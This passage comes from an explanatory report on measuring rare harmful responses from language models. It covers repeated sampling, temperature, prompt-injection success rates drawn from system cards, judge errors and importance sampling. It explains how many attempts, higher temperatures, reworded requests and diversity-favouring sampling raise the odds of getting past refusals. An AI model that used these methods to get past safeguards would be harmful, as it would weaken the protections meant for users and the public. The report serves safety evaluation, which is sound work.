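The last column is roughly the share of requests with $p$ above 1 in 10,000, because a request with $p$ = 1 in 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of producing harm in 10,000 samples, while one with $p$ = 3 in 10,000 has a 95% chance. By this estimate, about three quarters of the requests have at least the running example's harm probability with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with fewer than one in five with Olmo.

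Greedy decoding identified the least safe and the safest of the five models. But it gave the same result for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen (five requests each) and a similar one for Phi-4, although Phi-4 was much safer than both under repeated sampling.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the curve from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried this for attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. (By "Best-of-N" they mean repeated sampling.) They tested all twelve combinations of the two models, three automated attack methods and two judges, with 10,000 attempts per combination on each of 159 harmful requests.

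To imitate a small test, they drew 100 attempts per request from this pool and fitted a Beta distribution to the numbers of successes. They then extended the curve from the clean share observed at $n$ attempts to a larger number $N$:

$$\text{clean share at } N = \text{clean share at } n \times \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 25% of requests are clean after 100 attempts and $\alpha=0.4$, for instance, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 10%.

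The baseline took each request's observed success rate as its true $p$. It therefore underestimates the risk, because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, however large $N$ is. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 12.04 percentage points, compared with 1.66 for the Beta method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the errors listed for the twelve combinations average 1.66, which matches the abstract. Elsewhere the paper reports errors of 9.4 points for the baseline and 1.8 for the Beta method, so the baseline's error was about five to seven times as large, depending on the comparison.

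Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, one by 6 points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions tend to be low, which means they understate the risk. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in nine combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues had needed a more flexible distribution with an adjustable maximum, because in most of their data no prompt had a success rate above a ceiling such as 1% or 10%.

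When the total number of attempts is limited, trying many requests a moderate number of times each seems to work best. With about 800 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got an average error of 3.0 points from 80 requests with ten attempts each, 3.5 points from 40 requests with twenty each, and 3.4 points from 159 requests with five each.

The same formula can be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, the method predicted that one attack would succeed on 95% of requests after 466 attempts, and the measured number was 484. In two other cases it predicted 382 and 197, against measured values of 320 and 223. A small $\alpha$ makes such numbers grow very quickly. Halving the clean share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is 4 times for $\alpha=0.5$ and 76 times for $\alpha=0.16$, the value fitted to one of the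 attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. (The paper's prose describes a small $\alpha$ as meaning fast growth, but its formula implies the opposite.)

However, these attacks were strong. The fitted distributions imply that between 3% and 68% of first attempts succeeded, so 100 attempts per request produced plenty of successes to fit. In the running example, 100 attempts on one prompt produce no harmful response 99% of the time, and we could learn little about how small $p$ gets from a Beta distribution fitted to almost nothing but zeros. "Estimating harm probabilities too small to observe" covers methods for that situation.

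### Success rates by number of attempts in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran before releasing a model. A few report how attack success rates rise with the number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama software, and found that only Anthropic's showed results for repeated attempts.

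Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. For the earlier Fable 5, the rates are 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. The next table compares that result with three others: GPT-5.6 Sol, from a July 2026 card by Anthropic; Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*; and Opus 4.6 controlling a computer without extra safeguards, reported by VentureBeat. The last column gives the rate expected if every scenario had the same $p$.

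| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | With the same $p$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 100% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In each row, the measured rate is lower than the value in the last column, as expected when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

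The September card makes the unevenness plain. In a coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. If every scenario had that success rate, the chance that a given one would survive 200 attempts would be about 4 in a billion. Nine of the 40 survived. (A safety classifier had passed nearly all of these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and none of the attacks on the few that Fable 5.1 answered itself succeeded.)

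When Anthropic added probes that look for injected instructions, the share of successful attempts fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, a factor of 4.5. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell much less, from 31 to 18. If a scenario's $p$ falls from 10% to 2%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts still succeeds 98% of the time. Dividing $p$ by some factor has the same effect as dividing $n$ by it. In the running example, a filter that blocks 90% of harmful responses lowers the risk over 10,000 attempts from 63% to 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts again has a 63% chance of success.

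### Why safety rankings reverse

Suppose model A always answers 2% of harmful requests and answers each of the rest once in a million tries, while model B answers every request with probability 1 in 10,000. With one attempt per request, A answers about 200 times as many requests as B. After about 200 attempts per request, each model has answered about 2% of the requests at least once. After 10,000, A has answered 3% and B 63%. More attempts add few new requests to A's total because nearly all its harmful responses are to the 2% it answers on the first try.

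Two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in the study by Feng and colleagues behaved this way. The fitted distributions imply that one attack succeeds on 27% of first attempts ($\alpha = 0.16$) and the other on 15% ($\alpha = 0.37$). The attack that started lower overtook the other within 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that. Anthropic's July card has a smaller example of this kind of reversal. When Opus 4.8 controlled a computer with extended reasoning on, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios. With reasoning off, only 6.21% of attempts succeeded, but they were spread across 9 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the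 difference between 7 and 9 could easily be chance.

The right ranking depends on the threat. The share of requests with at least one harmful response counts a request once, whether it produced one harmful response or ten thousand, so it is the right measure when a determined attacker needs only one. If ordinary users each ask once, model A gives 200 times as many harmful responses as model B, and the single-attempt ranking is the right one.

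### When attempts are not independent

The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ assumes that attempts are independent and have the same $p$. Sending one prompt to a model in $n$ separate conversations comes close to meeting this assumption. But if a service returns a stored copy of its first answer or decodes greedily, further attempts add little or nothing to the chance of a harmful response. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier refusals become part of its input, which may change $p$ in either direction.

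Attackers who learn from failure raise $p$, the probability that an attempt produces a harmful response, so a curve based on their first attempts understates the risk. Whether or not the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful response cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities. If $p$ stays at 1 in 10,000, this limit is 10% for 1,000 attempts, only slightly above the 9.5% probability for independent attempts. For 10,000 attempts, the limit is 100% and therefore uninformative.

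Providers can also cut the attempts short. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't make hundreds of attempts unnoticed, because each one adds to the chance of detection. Suppose that every failed attempt carries a 1% risk of ending the attacker's access for good. In the running example, the attacker then gets a harmful response before losing access with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+0.01(1-p)}$$

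which is about 1%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. An attacker with many accounts, or with a downloaded copy of the model, faces no such limit.

### Judge errors accumulate too

A judge that reads 10,000 responses to a request has 10,000 chances to flag a harmless one. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the probability of at least one flag is

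$$1-\big(1-p\,s-(1-p)f\big)^n$$

With $f$ = 1 in 10,000, a request that never produces harm still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples, so it looks exactly like the request in the running example.

Harmful responses that the judge misses distort the results less than safe responses it wrongly flags. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses at random halves the effective $p$, so the measured curve takes twice as many attempts to reach each level. False flags push the curve towards 100% as attempts increase, even for a perfectly safe model.

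Angell and colleagues found that only 17.9% of requests to Olmo received any flag in 10,000 samples. If the judge's false positive rate was the same for every request, it cannot have been much above 2 in 100,000, or false flags alone would have produced a higher figure. False positives are therefore less of a concern for Olmo, whose responses may have been mostly plain refusals. The same limit doesn't apply to Llama-3.1-8B if that model wrote more borderline answers, which are harder to judge.

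Feng and colleagues report that two judges gave different success rates for the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The fitted distributions imply first-attempt success rates of 5.4% according to one judge and 3.2% according to the other. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6% and 88.0%, so the gap grew from about 2 points to almost 10. The same judge gave the higher rate at 1,000 attempts in all six pairings of attack and model, but the comparison does not show which judge was right.

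False flags distort results most for requests with only one or two flagged responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed 22% of the flagged responses to attacks. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being right, a request with ten flags would have a 92% chance of containing at least one harmful response, compared with 22% for a request with one flag. Human checking takes fairly little work here, because one confirmed response settles a request. For 313 requests, people could read the flagged responses to each until they found a harmful one, and the requests with few flags, where the doubt is greatest, would take the least reading.

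## What experiments show about temperature and harmful responses

In the running example, where the first token decides between refusing and complying, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 makes a harmful response over 400 times as likely. Most experiments are too small to measure such a change. With only a handful of samples per prompt, harmful responses appear mainly for prompts where their probability is several percent, and temperature matters much less for those prompts. If $p$ is 10% at temperature 1, the same odds rule gives 4% at 0.7 and 16% at 1.3.

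Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing decoding settings such as temperature could substantially raise the rate of harmful responses from safety-trained models (described in Howard, Su and colleagues, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026). Later experiments measured how the effect depends on temperature and the number of samples.

### Labels that change between seeds

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new sample. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses at one temperature did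 not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Over all 20 responses, the label changed for 24.9% of requests on average. This includes switches from refusal to partial help, so a changed label does not necessarily mean a harmful response. If partial help is counted as refusal, the figure falls to 11.4%.

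Many of the unstable requests were about copyright. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found 112 requests for copyrighted text, which had an average compliance rate of 45.9%. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable.

So these figures mostly describe requests for which harmful and harmless responses are both fairly common. Five responses to a prompt with $p$ = 10% have a 41% chance of including a harmful one, compared with 0.05% for the running example.

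Larsen recommends sampling at least three responses per request. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and the majority label of three responses matched it 95.1% of the time. But the majority label is the wrong measure if one harmful response is enough to matter, because a request with three harmful responses out of 20 would count as safe.

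### Why compliance was lowest at temperature 1

Compliance across the four models was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, even though labels varied most at that temperature for three of them. Based on Larsen's other counts, about 6% of all responses complied, so compliance at the three lower temperatures must have averaged about 7%.

Larsen suggests that some responses at temperature 1 were too incoherent to help anyone. Responses could run to 512 tokens, and no truncation removed unlikely tokens during sampling. The judge had no label for nonsense, so a garbled answer had to be given one of the three available labels.

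But two experiments provide evidence against this explanation. Grover's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, told to output only a number, did so in every response at temperature 1. This is weak evidence because a number takes only a few tokens. A more relevant experiment, described below, found that single responses were harmful no less often at temperature 1 than at 0.7. Without a count of incoherent responses, the cause of the low compliance remains uncertain.

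Judge noise explains some of the changed labels, but it is a poor explanation for the drop, because it adds label changes at every temperature and doesn't explain why compliance would fall at one of them. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was sampling at temperature 1, so it could label the same text differently on two readings. Among requests whose five responses at temperature 0 were identical, Larsen found that the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone.

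Disagreement between judges was a bigger problem. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labelled the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. Haiku labelled 2,915 of these responses as full compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same label to only 1,417 of them. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

### Repeated samples at temperature 0

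In practice, greedy decoding can give different responses to the same request, even though in theory a thousand samples should reveal no more than one. Larsen got five identical responses for 73.4% of requests with Llama, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5.

The likely cause is rounding. Graphics processors handle requests in batches, and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a logit. If two tokens are nearly tied for the highest logit, that change can affect which one is selected, and the rest of the response can then differ.

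Extra samples at temperature 0 therefore vary only where the top tokens' logits are nearly tied, so they don't reveal low-probability outputs. In the running example, the refusal token's logit is 9.2 higher than the harmful token's. Rounding errors are far too small to close that gap, so a developer could draw a million responses at temperature 0 without seeing the harmful one.

### One sample and a thousand

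Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent 100 harmful requests in their original wording to four open models. Two had extra defences: a version of Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, and a version of Llama 2 7B trained to resume refusing after it has begun to comply. The table shows the share of requests with at least one response that the StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. Beyer and colleagues report only one sample at temperature 0.

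| Model | Greedy, 1 sample | $T=0.7$, 1 | $T=1$, 1 | $T=0.7$, 100 | $T=1$, 100 | $T=0.7$, 1,000 | $T=1$, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 7% | 32% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 12% | 44% | 56% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 9% | 9% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks least safe at temperature 0 with one sample and at temperature 1 with 1,000 samples. The one-sample result is uncertain because the gap is only four requests. Across all their experiments, including those with attacks, Beyer and colleagues found that 16.4% of greedy (temperature 0) responses and 14.1% of single random samples were harmful, a difference that could be chance. Measured by average harm score instead of the 0.5 cutoff, Llama is slightly safer with greedy decoding, scoring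 0.14 compared with 0.15 at the other two temperatures.

The results at 1,000 samples are more consistent, with every model giving harmful responses to at least as many requests at temperature 1 as at temperature 0.7. But the number of samples mattered more than the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from 100 samples to 1,000 at temperature 0.7 increased the share of requests that got a harmful response by 17 percentage points, while going from temperature 0.7 to 1 at 1,000 samples increased it by 10.

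Some of these requests probably count only because the judge wrongly flagged a response. Two people checked 400 flagged responses from across the experiments. When the judge had flagged only one of a request's samples, the two people agreed that the sample was harmful 54% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at temperatures up to 2 with 1,000 samples per request. They found that success at eliciting harmful responses peaked near temperature 1, then fell sharply as the text became incoherent.

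### Why the peak can fall near temperature 1

The running example can produce such a peak. With 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one harmful opening is about 0.2% at temperature 0.7, 10% at 1 and 57% at 1.3. But an opening is useless to an attacker unless the rest of the answer makes sense.

Suppose the answer needs 300 more tokens. At each step, 10,000 irrelevant tokens together have 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1, and drawing any one of them ruins the answer.

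| Temperature | At least one harmful opening in 1,000 samples | At least one coherent harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| 1.1 | 21% | 6.1% |
| 1.2 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 | 57% | under 0.001% |

A higher temperature helps the attacker at the first token, where it makes a harmful opening more likely, but at each of the other 300 tokens it raises the chance of an error that makes the answer unusable. The peak would therefore be at a higher temperature for a shorter answer and a lower temperature for a longer one. A judge that flags harmful openings without checking whether the answer is usable would report the rates in the second column, and so a much higher risk at temperature 1.3 than a careful reader would.

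### Refusals at temperature 2

Truncation can keep text readable at high temperatures, so researchers can test refusals without incoherent output. Howard and colleagues gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They drew ten responses per prompt at each temperature, using a fixed truncation rule for each model, and labeled the responses by a vote among three judge models.

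On prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, they still refused 91.9% of the time on average at temperature 2. Some of the other 8.1% of responses were gibberish. Depending on the model, for 14.5% to 38% of these prompts, at least one of ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

A lost refusal isn't always harmful, because about half the prompts were ones that a model should answer, and models refuse some of those by mistake. Howard and colleagues measured harm directly only on prompts that the model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. On those prompts, 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful. That is about a hundred times the harm probability in the running example, though they call it a low risk. The rate is also small enough that judge errors could account for all of it, and there is no matching figure for temperature 1, so the effect of temperature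 is unknown.

Their analysis of Qwen2.5-7B suggests that refusal depends on more than the opening words. Of its 91 greedy refusals of one set of harmful requests, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. The model still refused 93% of the time on that dataset, so most samples that lost the stock phrase must have refused in other words. A model like this is safer at high temperature than the one in the running example, where a single unlucky token determines the outcome.

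Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the program first decodes greedily and checks whether the response begins like a refusal. If it does, the program returns that response to the user. Otherwise, the program discards the response and samples at the chosen temperature. This raised the share of refusals kept at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. In the running example, it would reduce the harm probability to zero at any temperature and any $n$, if the program recognised the refusal. It does not help with prompts that the model answers harmfully under greedy decoding.

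### More samples at temperature 1

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tested how the number and variety of responses affect safety. When they drew 64 responses per request from Qwen2.5-7B, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response rose steadily with temperature. They also drew up to 1,024 responses per request from four models at temperature 1 without truncation. The table averages their results over four sets of 100 harmful requests.

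| Model | 16 responses | 64 responses | 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0% | 42.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.3% | 77.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3% | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5% | 73.5% | 98.8% |

These rates are much higher than those from other studies. Angell and colleagues got a harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B for 63.9% of requests after 10,000 samples, while Hajra and colleagues got one for 99.3% after about 1,000. The two teams used different requests and probably different standards of harm.

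A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 200 would flag 99% of requests at this sample size, but a result from the larger Qwen3-32B makes false flags a less likely explanation. On one of the request sets, that model reached only 56% after 1,024 responses, which limits the judge's false positive rate on it to about 8 in 10,000. For false flags to explain the other models' results, those models would have to write many more harmless answers that look harmful than Qwen3-32B does.

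Hajra and colleagues also developed a method that starts 1,024 short responses and extends the ones that differ most in meaning. For 83% of requests, at least one of the 16 finished responses was harmful, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary samples. Favouring variety, without checking for harm, is enough to make harmful responses more common when the usual responses are refusals with much the same meaning. Very high temperatures reduced the method's success rate, again because the responses became incoherent.

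### How temperature and the number of samples combine

For a single prompt, a temperature with a higher $p$ is more likely to produce at least one harmful response at every $n$, because $1-(1-p)^n$ increases with $p$.

For a set of prompts it can. If temperature changes one prompt's $p$ by a small amount $\Delta p$, the chance of at least one harmful response to that prompt changes by about

$$n(1-p)^{n-1}\,\Delta p$$

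With one sample, the multiplier is 1 for every prompt. With 1,000 samples, it is about 905 for a prompt with $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and 0.04 for one with $p$ = 1%. The second prompt is almost certain to produce at least one harmful response in 1,000 samples, so a small change in its $p$ barely changes that probability.

Suppose a model complies nine times in ten with 15% of requests and once in 10,000 with the rest, with the first token deciding each time. Ignoring incoherence, the share of requests with at least one harmful response is:

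| Temperature | 1 sample | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.7 | 14.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 15.8% | 23% |
| 1.3 | 12.7% | 22% | 63% |

Going from one sample to 1,000 completely reverses the ranking of the temperatures. A higher temperature moves each prompt's $p$ towards one half, which lowers the risk from requests the model usually answers and raises it from those it almost always refuses. Beyer and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B have the same general shape.

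Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analysed the same effect in problem solving, with correct answers in place of harmful ones. They took 200 problems from each of two mathematics collections, drew 128 solutions to each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. They call this best-of-N, but it is repeated sampling. Temperature 1 was best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, a slightly higher temperature did worse than temperature 1 with one sample, but better once enough samples were drawn. A temperature of 1.2 did badly almost everywhere.

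Their explanation mostly matches the one above, but they wrongly argue that a higher temperature can help by increasing the variance of $p$ across problems. Because $1-(1-p)^n$ is concave in $p$, more variance lowers the share of problems solved for a given average $p$. Higher temperature helps when it makes $p$ more similar across problems, by lowering it on easy ones and raising it on hard ones.

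Comparing temperatures with one sample per request may make the higher temperature look safer, even when it is more likely to produce at least one harmful response for someone who makes a thousand attempts.

### High temperature followed by best-of-n selection

Developers sometimes raise the temperature to get more varied candidates for best-of-n selection. The incoherence that limits harm in the experiments above may then give less protection. A reward model will usually score garbled text low, so selection can discard it and return a coherent candidate, which may be harmful.

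The effects of temperature and selection can multiply. In the running example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increases the harm probability from 1 in 10,000 to 8.4 in 10,000. If truncation kept the harmful responses coherent and the scorer ranked them first, best-of-16 selection would return a harmful response 1.3% of the time. That is over 130 times the original probability, while selection alone can multiply it by at most 16.

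The opposite could also happen. At a high temperature, a 20-token refusal is much more likely to stay coherent than a 300-token harmful answer, so a scorer based mainly on coherence would score the refusal higher.

Nobody appears to have tested how temperature and best-of-n selection together affect harmful responses. Larsen, Beyer and colleagues, and Howard and colleagues varied the temperature without using a reward model to choose among the responses. In their filtered-selection experiments, Wachi and colleagues varied the number of candidates, the filter and the reward model, but not the temperature.

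### Who can change the temperature

Users of the newest Claude models have little or no control over temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they use Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature. The restriction also applies to less capable models, since Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes it as carrying over from Claude Opus 5. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, dates the removal of these settings to Claude Opus 4.7.

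The evidence on OpenAI's models is limited. A Drupal user, siva01, posted an error message showing that a model in the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 group had rejected the top-p setting. The user complained that the software also allowed temperatures that these models don't support.

Fixing the temperature removes one way of raising $p$, but an attacker can still send the same request many times. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 helps an attacker about as much as making 8.4 times as many attempts. Users of open-weight models run the sampling software themselves, so they can choose any temperature.

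The odds rule and the formulas for repeated sampling apply to models of any size, but the measured rates may change with size. Larsen tested no model above 12 billion parameters, and Beyer and colleagues tested none above 8 billion. Larger models were sometimes safer. Using the same requests for both models, Hajra and colleagues got a harmful response within 64 samples for 60% of requests to Qwen3-14B and 15% to Qwen3-32B. But on one dataset, the largest model Howard and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the smallest share of its refusals at temperature 2 (84%), while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 kept 95%.

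Some frontier models also reason before they answer. Claude Fable 5.2 always has its thinking mode on, so it may sample a long stretch of reasoning before it refuses or complies. Larsen cut responses off at 512 tokens and Howard and colleagues at 128, which leaves little room for such reasoning.

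## Estimating harm probabilities too small to observe

If a developer draws $N$ responses to a prompt and none is harmful, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$, the probability of a harmful response, is below about $3/N$. This is because the probability of seeing no harm, about $e^{-pN}$, stays above 5% until $pN$ reaches $\log 20$, which is almost exactly 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to samples larger than 30.

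By this rule, 1,000 harmless responses are still consistent with a $p$ of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the value in the running example. Ruling out a $p$ above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 harmless responses in a row, and ruling out a $p$ above 1 in a million takes 3 million.

Measuring $p$ takes even more draws. The relative error of a plain count is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful responses, or a million draws in the running example. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 draws give a 95% interval for $p$ of about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

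### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which harmful responses are common, and then corrects for the change. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the model being tested and $Q(y)$ its probability under the proposal. The developer draws $N$ responses from $Q$, labels each one, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

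where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate is right on average because each harmful response appears with probability $Q(y)$ and counts for $P(y)/Q(y)$ when it does. It therefore contributes $P(y)$, and these contributions add up to $p$.

Suppose the running example has just two harmful wordings, X and Y. The table compares two proposals that each give a harmful response half the time.

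| Wording | Tested model | Even proposal | Weight | Uneven proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.499 | 0.00004 |
| Y | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

If the proposal distribution produces harmful and harmless outputs equally often, about 50 of 100 samples are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0002. These weights sum to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives an estimated harm probability of 1 in 10,000. The relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need a million draws to match that.

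The uneven proposal also gives the right estimate on average, but 90% of sets of 100 samples contain no Y. In those sets the estimate is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. In most of the others, a single Y raises the estimate to about 8 in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts that correspond to these cases. If a share $r$ of the proposal's responses is harmful, then

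$$\frac{\text{variance of } \hat p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right)$$

where $D$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions over harmful responses. It is zero when the proposal makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor. For the uneven proposal it is 319, so an error of 10% would take about 64,000 samples.

A developer who had drawn only 100 responses would usually not notice this, because without a Y in the sample, every harmful response has the same weight and the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can't show whether the proposal covers harmful responses that the sample missed. If the proposal can never produce Y, drawing more responses from it will not reveal Y.

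Importance sampling does not correct judge errors either. Under either proposal in the table, harmless responses as a group are half as common as under the tested model, so a typical harmless response has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one such response in a sample of 100, that error adds about 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true $p$.

### Estimates from a less safe model

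Angell and colleagues used a less safe version of the tested model as the proposal. For each of 313 harmful requests, they drew 1,000 responses from this version and compared the weighted estimate with a plain count from 10,000 responses. Most estimates agreed with the counts. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

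This comparison left out requests for which the plain count was zero, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are much smaller, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small to check by plain sampling. That estimate would be far too low if the less safe model rarely used the tested model's most likely harmful wordings.

This estimator did less well in a later test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own estimator on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how far the average of five runs, each with 1,024 samples, was from a plain count. The last column gives the typical error that the formula above predicts for plain sampling with the same number of draws.

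| Harm probability | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble | Plain sampling, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly beats plain sampling here, probably because the harmful responses are common enough for plain sampling to work well. Liu and colleagues also tested a rarer event, a small model writing a toxic story, which has a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Compared with plain sampling, the best versions of their method were about twice as efficient, and a poorly chosen version was less efficient.

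The weighted ensemble from Liu and colleagues draws every token from the tested model. It grows many partial responses at once and pauses at intervals to group similar ones. It then copies responses in groups that look more likely to end in harm, drops some from other groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the sum of the harmful responses' final weights. The samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, the estimator from Angell and colleagues was 58% too low at the broadest setting, while most versions of the weighted ensemble were within 3%.

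Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities when the proposal distribution is good. Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in their most easily checked setting, their estimator was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the proposal. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. However, the events in this setting were appearances of particular tokens, which are easy to verify, while a harmful answer can take many more forms.

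### The same request in other words

Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much $p$ depends on wording. They asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 plain rewrites of each request, with no attempt to get around the safety training, and estimated the harm probability for each. Rewriting often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28% with the worst rewrite.

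The exact size of such a jump is uncertain because nobody can verify the lower figure, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewrites had an effect. The table shows the share of 100 requests that produced at least one harmful response in 100 draws.

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A careful estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the risk when people ask the same thing in their own words. If the probability of harm $p$ is 0.01% for each of 24 wordings and 10% for one other, the average over all 25 is about 0.41%, which is 41 times the typical wording's $p$.

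### Extrapolating between two models

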